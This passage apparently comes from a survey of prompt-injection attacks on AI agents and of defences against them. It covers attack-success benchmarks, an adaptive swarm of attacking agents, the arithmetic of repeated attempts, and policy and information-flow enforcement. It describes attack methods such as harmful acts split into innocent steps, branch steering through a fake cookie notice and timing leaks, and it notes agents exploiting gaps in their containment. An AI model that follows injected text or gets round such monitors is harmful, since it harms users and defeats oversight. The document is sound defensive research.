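| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between two versions of Opus is progress against attacks that skilled people wrote. But they finished writing the attacks before Anthropic tested Opus 5 with them. The fifteen attempts are fifteen attacks from a stored collection, and nobody revised the fifteenth after seeing the first fourteen fail. The benchmark is a better fixed test than its predecessors, but it does not measure how well Opus 5 resists an attacker who adapts to it.

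The two OpenAI results near the bottom are more surprising. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's success rate fell sharply. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly better than GPT-5.5 against Gray Swan's contestants. Resistance learned from one attacker may transfer poorly to attacks that others invent, or GPT-5.5 may already have had much of the benefit from earlier training. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, testing its own models without their extra safeguards and its competitors' models through their public services. Any extra safeguards in those services would have favoured the competitors.

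### Tests in which the attacker could practise

Anthropic also tested its models against more adaptive attackers. For coding and operating a screen, it used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that combines automated search, reinforcement learning and human ideas. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario. For web browsing, professional attackers supplied injections for 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of training, with ten attempts in each. The results are for models that reason before they act.

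| | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, share of attempts | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Coding, scenarios broken | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Screen, share of attempts | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Screen, scenarios broken | 7 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser, share of attempts | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Browser, scenarios broken | 81 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

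The safeguards in the browser tests were Anthropic's auto mode, which checks what the agent reads for injected instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* rightly stresses that Opus 5's result of zero successful attacks depends on these safeguards. Even so, most of the improvement since Opus 4.8 is in the model, because Opus 4.8 with auto mode on had already let through only one attack in the whole browser test.

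All 1,290 attempts failed, but if they were independent, a true success rate as high as 0.23% would still produce that result one time in twenty. The ten attempts within a scenario probably resemble each other, so it may be safer to count scenarios. By the same standard, zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with attackers breaking up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. The result also covers only the kinds of attack tested. Rehberger's later attack on auto mode, for example, contained no injected instruction for the first check to find.

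Anthropic argues that these tests are harsher than real life because Shade can practise on the very scenario in which it will be scored, while a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the victim has set up an agent and risks detection with each failure. That argument is fair for someone's private mailbox but weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can subscribe to the product, build a similar mailbox and practise there without alerting anyone. The coding test was also milder than it looks in one respect, because Shade developed its attacks on earlier models and Anthropic then tried them on the new ones, so nobody had tuned them against Opus 5.

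Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test included. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became more resistant to hostile text in web pages and tool results but less resistant to hostile text that users paste into the conversation. Pasted text arrives with the user's role, so learning to resist instructions in tool results does not prepare a model to resist those in pasted text. The finding suggests that Opus 5.5 learned something about where instructions come from, as developers intend, but that what it learned is reliable only when role labels identify the source correctly.

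### A swarm of attacking agents

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, less than 1% of the attacks transferred from Gray Swan's competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker to test whether the problem was solved or the attackers had only fallen behind.

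The evaluation began with 100 scenarios, each of which combines two unrelated sets of tools. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the agent also has tools for recording health data. The attacker controls part of the last tool result, which confirms the booking, and tries to make the agent log a particular blood pressure and heart rate. An attack counts as successful only if the agent's next step is to call the right tool with almost exactly the right values.

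The attacker is a group of 16 language model agents in eight teams of two. In each scenario they work as follows.

1. Each team receives a description of a strategy that has worked before, with examples, but may depart from it.
2. An agent writes an injection and tests it on the defending model. It sees what the defender did and a score, which gives partial credit for, say, calling the right tool with a wrong value.
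3. The agent posts notes for its teammate, reads summaries of the other teams' notes, and looks at the best injections anyone has found.
4. It revises its injection and tests again, up to 20 times.

The whole group can therefore query the defender up to 320 times. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model in these tests, so the results measure the models' own resistance. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the defender resisted every attempt. The first four columns of figures cover the first 150 queries, and the last covers all 320.

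| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.7 Flash | 3.8 Flash | 4 Argon | 4 Argon, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

In the first set of runs by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack from the Flash models. When Argon itself was the attacker, it failed in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 by the end. In a second set of runs, 3.8 Flash occasionally succeeded, and Argon resisted 99.1% of the time. As an attacker, Argon was better than the weaker models at making an unrelated action look like part of the user's task and at choosing words that did not arouse the defender's suspicion. Its agents also consulted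 the shared list of best results more often and moved to promising strategies sooner.

### What harmless goals can show

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose attack goals that do little damage, such as logging a false heart rate. A model may refuse to send someone's passwords to a stranger because it recognises theft, even if it has misidentified the source of the instruction. When the goal is harmless, the only reason to refuse is that the instruction came from a tool result. The test therefore measures whether the model follows the instruction hierarchy, separately from whether it can recognise dangerous requests.

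The 34% failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how often an attacker could steal something from Argon's users. Some of those injections would fail if the goal were openly malicious. Others would fail because a classifier outside the model caught them or the product asked the user to confirm.

But many harmful actions look innocent, including the emails in the meeting notes example. Kurakin and colleagues also point out that an attacker could divide a harmful act into innocent steps. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they make a ransomware attack. Their experiment requires only one tool call, so it does not show that an agent would complete every step of such an attack.

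A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to real conditions. It used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, where the attacker's goals are mostly malicious, and left Google's outside defences on. The attacker was GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, limited to 25 queries. It broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of the 80 scenarios (7.5%), compared with 2 for an existing public attack tool. 3.6 Flash had much higher failure rates in the main experiment, but the query budget, goals and defences all differed, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the malicious goals.

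### What repeated attempts do to a rate

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, assumes that each of *k* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*. It predicts more successes than published results show.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from February 2026, succeeded more often when attackers could try repeatedly. VentureBeat reports from the model's system card that, when it operated a screen without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. With safeguards, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%. Gray Swan's tests show the same pattern, including an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5 covered in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

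| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula fails because the scenarios differ in difficulty. A published single-attempt rate is an average over scenarios, some of which are easy for the attacker and some nearly impossible. The correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario separately and then takes the average:

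*S*(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σ [ 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)<sup>*k*</sup> ]

- *S*(*k*) is the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks within *k* attempts, on average.
- *N* is the number of scenarios, and the sum runs over all of them.
- *p*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in scenario *i*.

Anthropic's later screen tests used 14 scenarios, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. If three scenarios could not be broken and each attempt at the other 11 had a 22.7% chance of success, the average success rate per attempt would be 22.7% × 11/14, or 17.8%. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would almost certainly have broken all 11, which gives the measured 78.6%. The real scenarios were surely less uniform, but this shows how a 17.8% rate per attempt and a 78.6% rate after 200 attempts can both be true.

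Opus 5's results show this unevenness. Attackers succeeded in 0.54% of attempts on the screen tests, or about 15 of 2,800, and all of those successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. All 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed. The average therefore understates the risk for a user whose work resembles the one weak scenario.

An attacker who learns from failures becomes more likely to succeed as the attempts go on. Argon broke 13 of its own 100 scenarios in the first 150 queries and 34 by the 320th. At a constant rate it would have broken about 28, and uneven difficulty should have lowered that number, since the easiest scenarios are broken first. With only 100 scenarios, chance may account for part of the difference, but one would expect a rising success rate from agents that share notes.

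Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found a more abrupt version of this pattern with direct injection. Their attacker tried to extract secrets from the developer's instructions, sending ten messages per round and rewriting the best ones for the next. None of the defences that relied on the model had failed completely after 25 rounds, but all of them did within 300, so a test that stopped at round 25 would have overrated them. Usually, scores stayed near zero for a long period before all the secrets suddenly leaked. Simple rules in the instructions failed at round 49, and a written instruction hierarchy lasted until round 247.

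Deep and colleagues mostly tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, and some of them work for a company that sells security tools. They also report no leaks in 15,000 attacks when a filter checked the model's output. But they counted only exact copies of the secrets or of phrases from the instructions as leaks, and the filter also blocked only exact copies, so a disguised secret could have passed the filter without being counted.

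### From a rate to a number of victims

A company that runs an agent for many people needs to know how many attacks will succeed in total. Suppose its users give the agent 10 million tasks a day that involve outside text, and one in 10,000 of those tasks includes an injection. The second figure is invented because nobody has published a reliable one. The agent would then encounter 1,000 injections a day.

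| Chance that an injection succeeds | Basis | Expected successes per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | Opus 5, one attempt, Gray Swan attacks | 2 | 730 |
| 3.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt, Gray Swan attacks | 31 | about 11,300 |
| 7.5% | Opus 5 in its one weak screen scenario | 75 | about 27,400 |

These expected numbers are correct even if the attempts are not independent, because averages add up either way. Dependence changes how the successes are spread over time. An average of two a day could mean two unconnected victims every day, or none for months and then hundreds in an afternoon, when someone posts a working injection on a page that many agents visit. The second pattern is more likely, because an attacker who has found a working text can reuse it.

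The first two rows probably overstate the danger from ordinary attackers. Gray Swan's attacks were the best work of many skilled contestants, and products add safeguards that the Claude tests did not include. The same rows could understate the danger from a careful attacker, who would practise in private and release only an injection that already worked. The company would then face the success rate of the attacker's best injection, as in the third row, rather than the average over all attempted injections.

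By the same arithmetic, if an organisation's agent meets *n* injections a year and the organisation accepts a yearly probability *r* that at least one will succeed, the success rate per injection, *p*, must be no more than about *r*/*n* when *p* and *r* are small. A firm that expects 1,000 injections a year and accepts a 1% chance needs a rate of at most one in 100,000. That is 200 times lower than Opus 5's single-attempt rate on the Gray Swan attacks.

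Showing that a model has reached such a rate would be harder still. To be 95% confident that a rate is below *p*, a tester needs about 3/*p* attempts with no success, or 300,000 here. The attempts would also have to represent what future attackers will do, and no number of attempts can establish that they do. A firm that can tolerate one success a year, rather than a 1% chance of one, needs a rate of one in 1,000, which Opus 5 with its safeguards may already achieve.

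### Whether attack or defence gains more from better models

The swarm study allows a rough comparison, because Kurakin and colleagues used several generations of Gemini as both attacker and defender. When each model faced an attacker of its own generation with 150 queries, 3.6 Flash resisted 17% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash 82%, 3.8 Flash 73% and 4 Argon 87%. The attackers also improved over that period, so by this measure Google's defences have improved more than its attackers have.

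General ability alone did not produce that gain. Kimi K3, a highly capable model, resisted 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini attacker, in only 9% of scenarios. In Anthropic's browser tests without safeguards, attackers succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 but only 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, a less capable model. Developers have to train specifically for resistance, while attacking skill seems to improve with general ability. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that skill in other kinds of cyberattack predicts skill at injection, and Argon was far ahead in both. Apart from Argon's lead, their evidence is thin. It covers five models, and GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on a hacking test but did no better against Argon.

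A defending model also stops improving once a company deploys it, while attackers can switch to each new model as it appears. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attacks from itself 73% of the time, but resisted attacks from Argon only 34% of the time. An organisation that keeps the same agent for a year should expect the agent's resistance to fall.

Attackers also benefit from sharing what they learn. Kurakin and colleagues kept the swarm's list of strategies fixed in most of their tests. When they let Argon start with an empty list and add each successful strategy as it went through the scenarios, 3.8 Flash resisted 5% of the time, compared with 35% when the list stayed empty. Criminals who trade working injections would gain in the same way.

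For now, developers have access that outside attackers lack. The Gemini attackers ran without safety classifiers, which members of the public cannot turn off, and commercial models may refuse to write injections. The best open-weight attackers in the study, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, broke only about 3% of Argon's scenarios within 150 queries. The study also supports OpenAI's argument that a developer benefits from reading its own model's private reasoning. When 3.8 Flash was given Argon's reasoning, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%.

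That lead lasts only until outsiders have a model as good as Argon, and open-weight models are some months behind. If developers keep retraining and users switch promptly to the new versions, defence will probably stay ahead of most attackers. But it is still far from stopping the best ones. Argon was the most resistant model in the study, yet a copy of Argon given 320 tries attacked it successfully in a third of the scenarios.

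## What enforcement outside the model costs and fails to cover

A rule in ordinary software gives the same answer on an attacker's 320th attempt as on the first, and no trained model has been that consistent. But somebody has to write the rule, the software needs to know where each piece of data came from, and the restrictions prevent some useful work. A rule also can't stop a harmful action that looks exactly like a legitimate one.

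### Turning a request into a rule

Suppose a user tells an agent to send Bob the file he asked for. A reference monitor can't check an outgoing email against that request, so it needs a rule such as "allow one email, to this address, with this file attached". Only Bob's email, which is untrusted, shows which file he asked for. If the rule's author reads that email, a hostile sentence in it can influence the rule; otherwise, the rule has to allow any file or none.

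A phone app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent gets a new job with every request and would need new permissions each time. Another language model could write them, but the system's security would then depend on how well that model understood the request, because the monitor would enforce the permissions exactly as written, even if they were wrong.

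To exclude such errors, someone would have to show that the rule and the request always agree. The position paper calls this condition mutual entailment:

for every reachable state *s* and every action *a*, *N* permits *a* in *s* if and only if *P* permits *a* in *s*

- *N* is the request in natural language.
- *P* is the formal policy that the monitor enforces.

If *P* permits more than *N*, an attacker can use the difference, and if it permits less, the agent may be unable to finish the job. No program can directly check whether *P* and *N* match, because an English request leaves some cases unclear, such as whether "what he asked for" includes a draft Bob mentioned in passing. A second model could judge those cases, but its answers would also be uncertain. The paper therefore suggests weaker goals, all of which it lists as open research problems. Developers could fix the meaning of words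 like "sensitive", restrict requests and rules to forms that are easier to compare, or limit how far *P* and *N* may differ.

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports that when a model wrote access rules in a single attempt, 62.5% of the policies meant to deny something were wrong. Some contained no active prohibition at all, and such errors can pass every syntax check. In 60% of the policies that depended on who owned a record, the model left out that condition, which gave access to the wrong people. These figures are for the simple baseline that the paper's method improves on, so they show the risk of careless generation, not the best that models can do.

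### Systems that write policies automatically

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task and ordinary software enforces it. The model receives only the user's request and information that the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy allowed messages from the user to company addresses if the subject line contained "urgent", and prohibited deletion.

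An agent using Conseca completed 12.0 of 20 office tasks on average, compared with 14.0 for an agent with no policy. An agent under a fixed ban on all changes completed none. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

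That exception is the same problem as Bob's email. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the policy model cannot predict which actions a task will need when the details are in text it isn't allowed to read. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that an attacker who controls the planning model could have it propose a series of harmless-looking actions that the policy permits individually but that do damage together.

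*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. In Bob's case, the first policy might permit only a search for his email. After the agent reads it, a language model proposes a second policy that also permits opening the budget and sending it to him. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the tool calls that the two policies permit. The new policy takes effect automatically unless it permits calls that the old one didn't, in which case someone has to approve it. An injection might fool the model into proposing a policy that permits emailing a stranger, but that policy can't take effect without approval.

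Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another benchmark of attacks on agents, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Utility stayed about the same. However, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy in these tests, to represent a careless user. The solver blocks nothing in that setting, so the improvement came from the policy model's decisions, which carry no guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

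Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo expanded permissions, so people would have few approval requests to read. This is a good answer to the complaint that people stop reading them. But the person must still know whether the task needs each extra permission. Most failures on ASB involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

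The solver in Progent shows whether one policy is broader than another, but not whether either matches what the user wants. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that instead checks model-written policies against fixed security requirements, and deploys a policy only if a solver finds no case that violates a requirement. This guarantees that deployed policies meet the written requirements, but it doesn't cover any requirement that was left out.

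Automatic generation can also produce rules that are too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) started with 88 written rules for an agent that handles medical records, 23 of which other researchers had already coded by hand. Mondl and colleagues had one model translate the rules into code, a program check the code for errors and contradictions, and a second model judge whether its meaning was right. This method covered more of the 88 rules than the manual work had.

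Mondl and colleagues then applied the policies to recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks. Among runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the policies blocked all 89 in one setting and 79 of 84 in another. The rules that blocked the most actions required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before making a change. Those are sensible precautions, and the researchers count the blocked actions as violations that the narrower rules had missed. But they measured only how much of the written policy their system enforced, not how much work an agent could still do under it. They also warn, from their own field testing, that developers respond to overly narrow rules by switching the protection off.

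### How everything becomes untrusted

Information-flow control has a different problem. A language model mixes everything in its context window, so the software normally cannot tell which input affected which part of the output. To be safe, it has to give every output the labels of every input. The following example shows how this could affect an assistant over two days.

1. The assistant reads the meeting notes, which outsiders can edit. Its context is now untrusted.
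2. It opens the salary file to answer another question. Everything it writes from now on is both untrusted and confidential, including sentences that have nothing to do with salaries.
3. It saves a short record of the day's work to its long-term memory. The software gives that record both labels.
4. The next morning, it loads the record before booking a dentist's appointment. The new session is now untrusted and confidential too, so the policy refuses to let the assistant contact the dentist.

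Researchers call this label creep or label explosion. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove in *APPA* that if an action fails because its context is too untrusted or too confidential, reading more can add restrictions but can't make the action permissible. Passing the text through a quarantined model doesn't help either. *SPA* (2026) explains that the model's output must inherit the labels of everything it read, because otherwise an attacker could use the model to get hostile text labeled as trusted.

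Practical systems often make the labels broader still. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command line for agents that tracks the labels of files and network connections. The command line keeps one label for everything in a shell context and one for each network endpoint, so a website's own documentation and a stranger's comment on the same server would have the same label.

Dividing the work among several agents can slow the spread of sensitive data. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without language models in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data, and the researchers measured the share of calls that were sensitive or ran after their agent had received sensitive data. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised that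 share by about 5 percentage points over the ideal arrangement. Connecting every agent directly to every other did not raise it.

Using more agents also lowered the share, but connecting every pair directly takes 10 connections for five agents and 190 for twenty, and the software has to monitor each one. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls with a sensitive label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that better organisation cannot solve the problem without some way to remove labels. Their measure probably overstates the practical loss, because a real policy would still permit many of the affected calls.

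### Exceptions, influence tests and finer labels

The established way to remove a label is a controlled exception. Declassification lets the system release particular confidential data, and endorsement lets it treat particular untrusted data as trusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* distinguishes endorsing data from approving an action. Approval lets one action through but leaves the context untrusted, so the next action may need approval too. If the user endorses a document before the agent reads it, the context stays trusted, and reading the document does not cause later actions to need approval. The user therefore answers fewer questions, but a mistaken endorsement has wider consequences than a mistaken approval.

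The software must also stop an attacker from triggering the exception. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, a programming language for agents, an endorsement has no effect if untrusted data determined whether the program reached it. Endorsing a value leaves its confidentiality label in place. It also doesn't change the value itself, so if an attacker has swapped an address, the wrong address remains after the user endorses it.

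Kravchenko and colleagues built a system that looks for a permitted exception whenever it blocks an action. It can request a ruling that applies only to that exact call. It can also run an approved program that removes secrets from the data, or start a temporary copy of the agent to read the untrusted text. The copy returns an answer in a fixed format and the software discards the copy's context, so the original agent's labels do not change. Utility in their tests was between 64.2% and 91%, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The rulings can come from a person, a fixed rule or another language model, but using a model makes the decision uncertain again.

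Another remedy is to measure which inputs influenced an action. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a system that removes one piece of the context at a time before a sensitive action. If an untrusted passage influences the action more than the user's request does, the system cleans that passage. *GIF* (2026) proposes slightly changing the embeddings of each passage and measuring how much the model's output shifts. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the influential messages and regenerates the answer from those alone, so that the answer can carry fewer labels.

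These tests could recover much of the lost usefulness, but they replace a guarantee with a measurement, and an attacker can try to stay below the threshold. They also measure influence, which isn't always harmful. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a test of whether the user's task would still justify an action if outside text could supply only evidence and values. This test would catch the request for the salary file in the meeting notes, but it would probably miss the swapped address, because the user wanted the notes to supply an address.

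Finer labels would help. An agent could label each message separately, or each part of a web page by the site it came from. A hostile advertisement would then not affect the label of the article beside it unless the model read both, because reading both combines their labels.

### Work that depends on what the text says

Isolation limits an agent most when its next step depends on untrusted text. Examples include carrying out the requests in a manager's email, repairing a fault reported by a stranger, and installing software according to its documentation. A planner that never reads the text must either guess what to do or plan for every possibility.

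The table shows how much of an undefended agent's utility remained with each defense in tests without attacks. The rows for Jacob and colleagues cover agents that pass only numbers and fixed choices to the acting model, and the rows for Costa and colleagues cover FIDES with GPT-4o.

| Type of task | Study | Share of utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product from reviews | Jacob and colleagues | all |
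| Arranging a meeting by email | Jacob and colleagues | all |
| Email, calendar and files | Costa and colleagues | 79% |
| Repairing software from a bug report | Jacob and colleagues | 66% |
| Booking travel | Costa and colleagues | 59% |
| Banking | Costa and colleagues | 53% |
| Team chat and web pages | Costa and colleagues | 51% |

The rows cover different models and defences, so small differences between them mean little. The tasks that lost nothing are those where the agent needs only a score or a time slot. A bug report loses much of its value when software reduces it to a category and some line numbers.

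Supporters of isolation reply that most tasks need less untrusted text than agents now read. Wen and colleagues' system returned only the fields its main model had specified, and it completed slightly more tasks than an undefended agent. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, give the example of an agent that needs one email address but receives a whole contact record, including a comments field where an attacker could write. In their system, a model specifies the data and format needed before each tool call and afterwards extracts only that data, so a field that must contain a date, for example, has no room for an instruction.

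The first part of Yu and colleagues' defence fails when the task needs a long passage, such as an email the user wants summarised. The second part then gives the passage to a model and treats the text as suspicious if the model requests a tool in response. Together, the two parts kept average attack success below 1% on AgentDojo, but the second part still relies on a model to judge hostile text.

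### Isolation for agents that operate a screen

Agents that work through a screen seem the least suited to planning in advance, because they normally look at the screen before every click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports an attempt in which the planner writes the whole program before anything looks at the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. At each stage, a quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks the description against a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible", and the program follows the matching branch.

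The plans have to be much longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52, 5 and 4. About half of each plan never runs. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES, which consults the planner again at every step, used 29.6 times as many.

The study's main result is that isolation keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation, it completed 62 (57%) with isolation when given up to five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. Results varied widely by application.

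| Application | Tasks still completed, within five attempts |
|---|---|
| VS Code (programming) | 11 of 12 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 7 of 8 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 8 of 12 |
| Chrome (web browsing) | 8 of 14 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 7 of 17 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 4 of 13 |
| VLC (video) | 0 of 4 |

Five attempts are reasonable for changing a font but not for sending a payment, and a real user would also need a way to tell which attempt had worked. However, the results depended mainly on the planner. Three very different screen-reading models all completed between 65% and 68% of another set of tasks when working from such plans. The study's planners date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

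### Harm inside permitted actions

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and a new supplier's account number appears only on the invoice. The policy has to accept a number from that document, or the agent could never pay a new supplier. If an attacker has altered the invoice, the agent calls the right tool with a value from the permitted source and pays the attacker. The labels are correct and the call follows the policy, so the monitor allows it. The same checks would also allow a recommendation based on fake reviews or a summary that leaves out a warning.

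The guarantees of most of these systems exclude such harms. Shi and colleagues state that Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent writes. Kravchenko and colleagues note that a hijacked copy of their agent can still return a false answer if the format allows it, and they leave whoever configures the system to decide whether to trust that answer.

Agents that operate a screen are especially exposed because their plans contain many branches, and an attacker can influence which one the program follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering. For example, an advertisement can imitate a cookie notice. The quarantined model then reports a notice, and the program clicks on it as planned and lands on the attacker's site. The paper tests two checks, one that compares the screenshot with the page's underlying code and another that asks a second model to confirm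 the first model's report. Attacks got past both, and making the checks stricter caused them to reject legitimate pages as well.

The attacker still has much less freedom, because they can influence only choices that the plan already contains. A plan for changing a font, for example, has no branch that transfers money. For the choices that remain, the remedy is usually a second source of information. The company could phone the supplier on a number it already had, or hold the first payment to any new account for review. Businesses use these measures against human fraud, and they work even if the agent has misread the invoice.

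### Side channels and faults in the monitor

Information can also escape without any tool sending it. If an agent takes longer to answer when a file contains a certain name, an outsider who can time the answers can infer whether the name is there. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude such timing leaks from their guarantee. The agent's choice of actions can also leak data. If its plan makes ten yes-or-no checks on private data, and the result of each visibly changes what the agent does, an observer can distinguish up to 1,024 combinations of results.

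Each leak through the choice of action is small, so an attacker would need many runs to extract a whole document. This protects a long file somewhat, but it does little to protect a password or a diagnosis. CaMeL's strict mode can block these leaks by tracking implicit flows.

Finally, the enforcing software can have faults, and capable agents have already found and exploited gaps in systems meant to contain them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers can at least improve such software without undoing earlier gains. As long as the enforcement works correctly, forbidding one more action never permits a previously forbidden one. Retraining a model does not guarantee this, as the mixed results for Claude Opus 5.5 showed.

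### What products had adopted by late 2026

Vendors adopted the simpler controls first. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes Claude Code as combining permission rules and an optional sandbox with a model that assesses actions. Google's *Gemini CLI changelog* records work in December 2025 on a policy engine that can allow individual shell commands in its command-line agent. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock AgentCore, which Mondl and colleagues cite, covers writing agent policies in natural language.

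Information-flow control had reached developers, but mostly as an optional addition. Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework on 20 May 2026, and its *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes based on GitHub Copilot's command-line agent and the Model Context Protocol. Microsoft wrote in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) that most agents in production still relied on either a defensive system prompt or a handmade list of permitted actions, and that neither was deterministic. Software can enforce such a list exactly, so this criticism is unfair to the lists. Their weakness is that they usually don't account for the source of the data in a permitted action.

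Explanations for the slow adoption come mainly from researchers, since vendors rarely explain what they have left out. The position paper cites engineering work, slower performance and lost usefulness. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent and that FIDES requires them to label every data source in advance.

Newer systems are designed to reduce this work. Kravchenko and colleagues' system lets developers add labels gradually and treats the source of unlabelled data as unknown until an action depends on it. Progent can protect an existing agent without changes to its code if the user routes the agent's connections through a proxy. But the proxy only checks calls that pass through it, so it misses calls to tools built into the agent.
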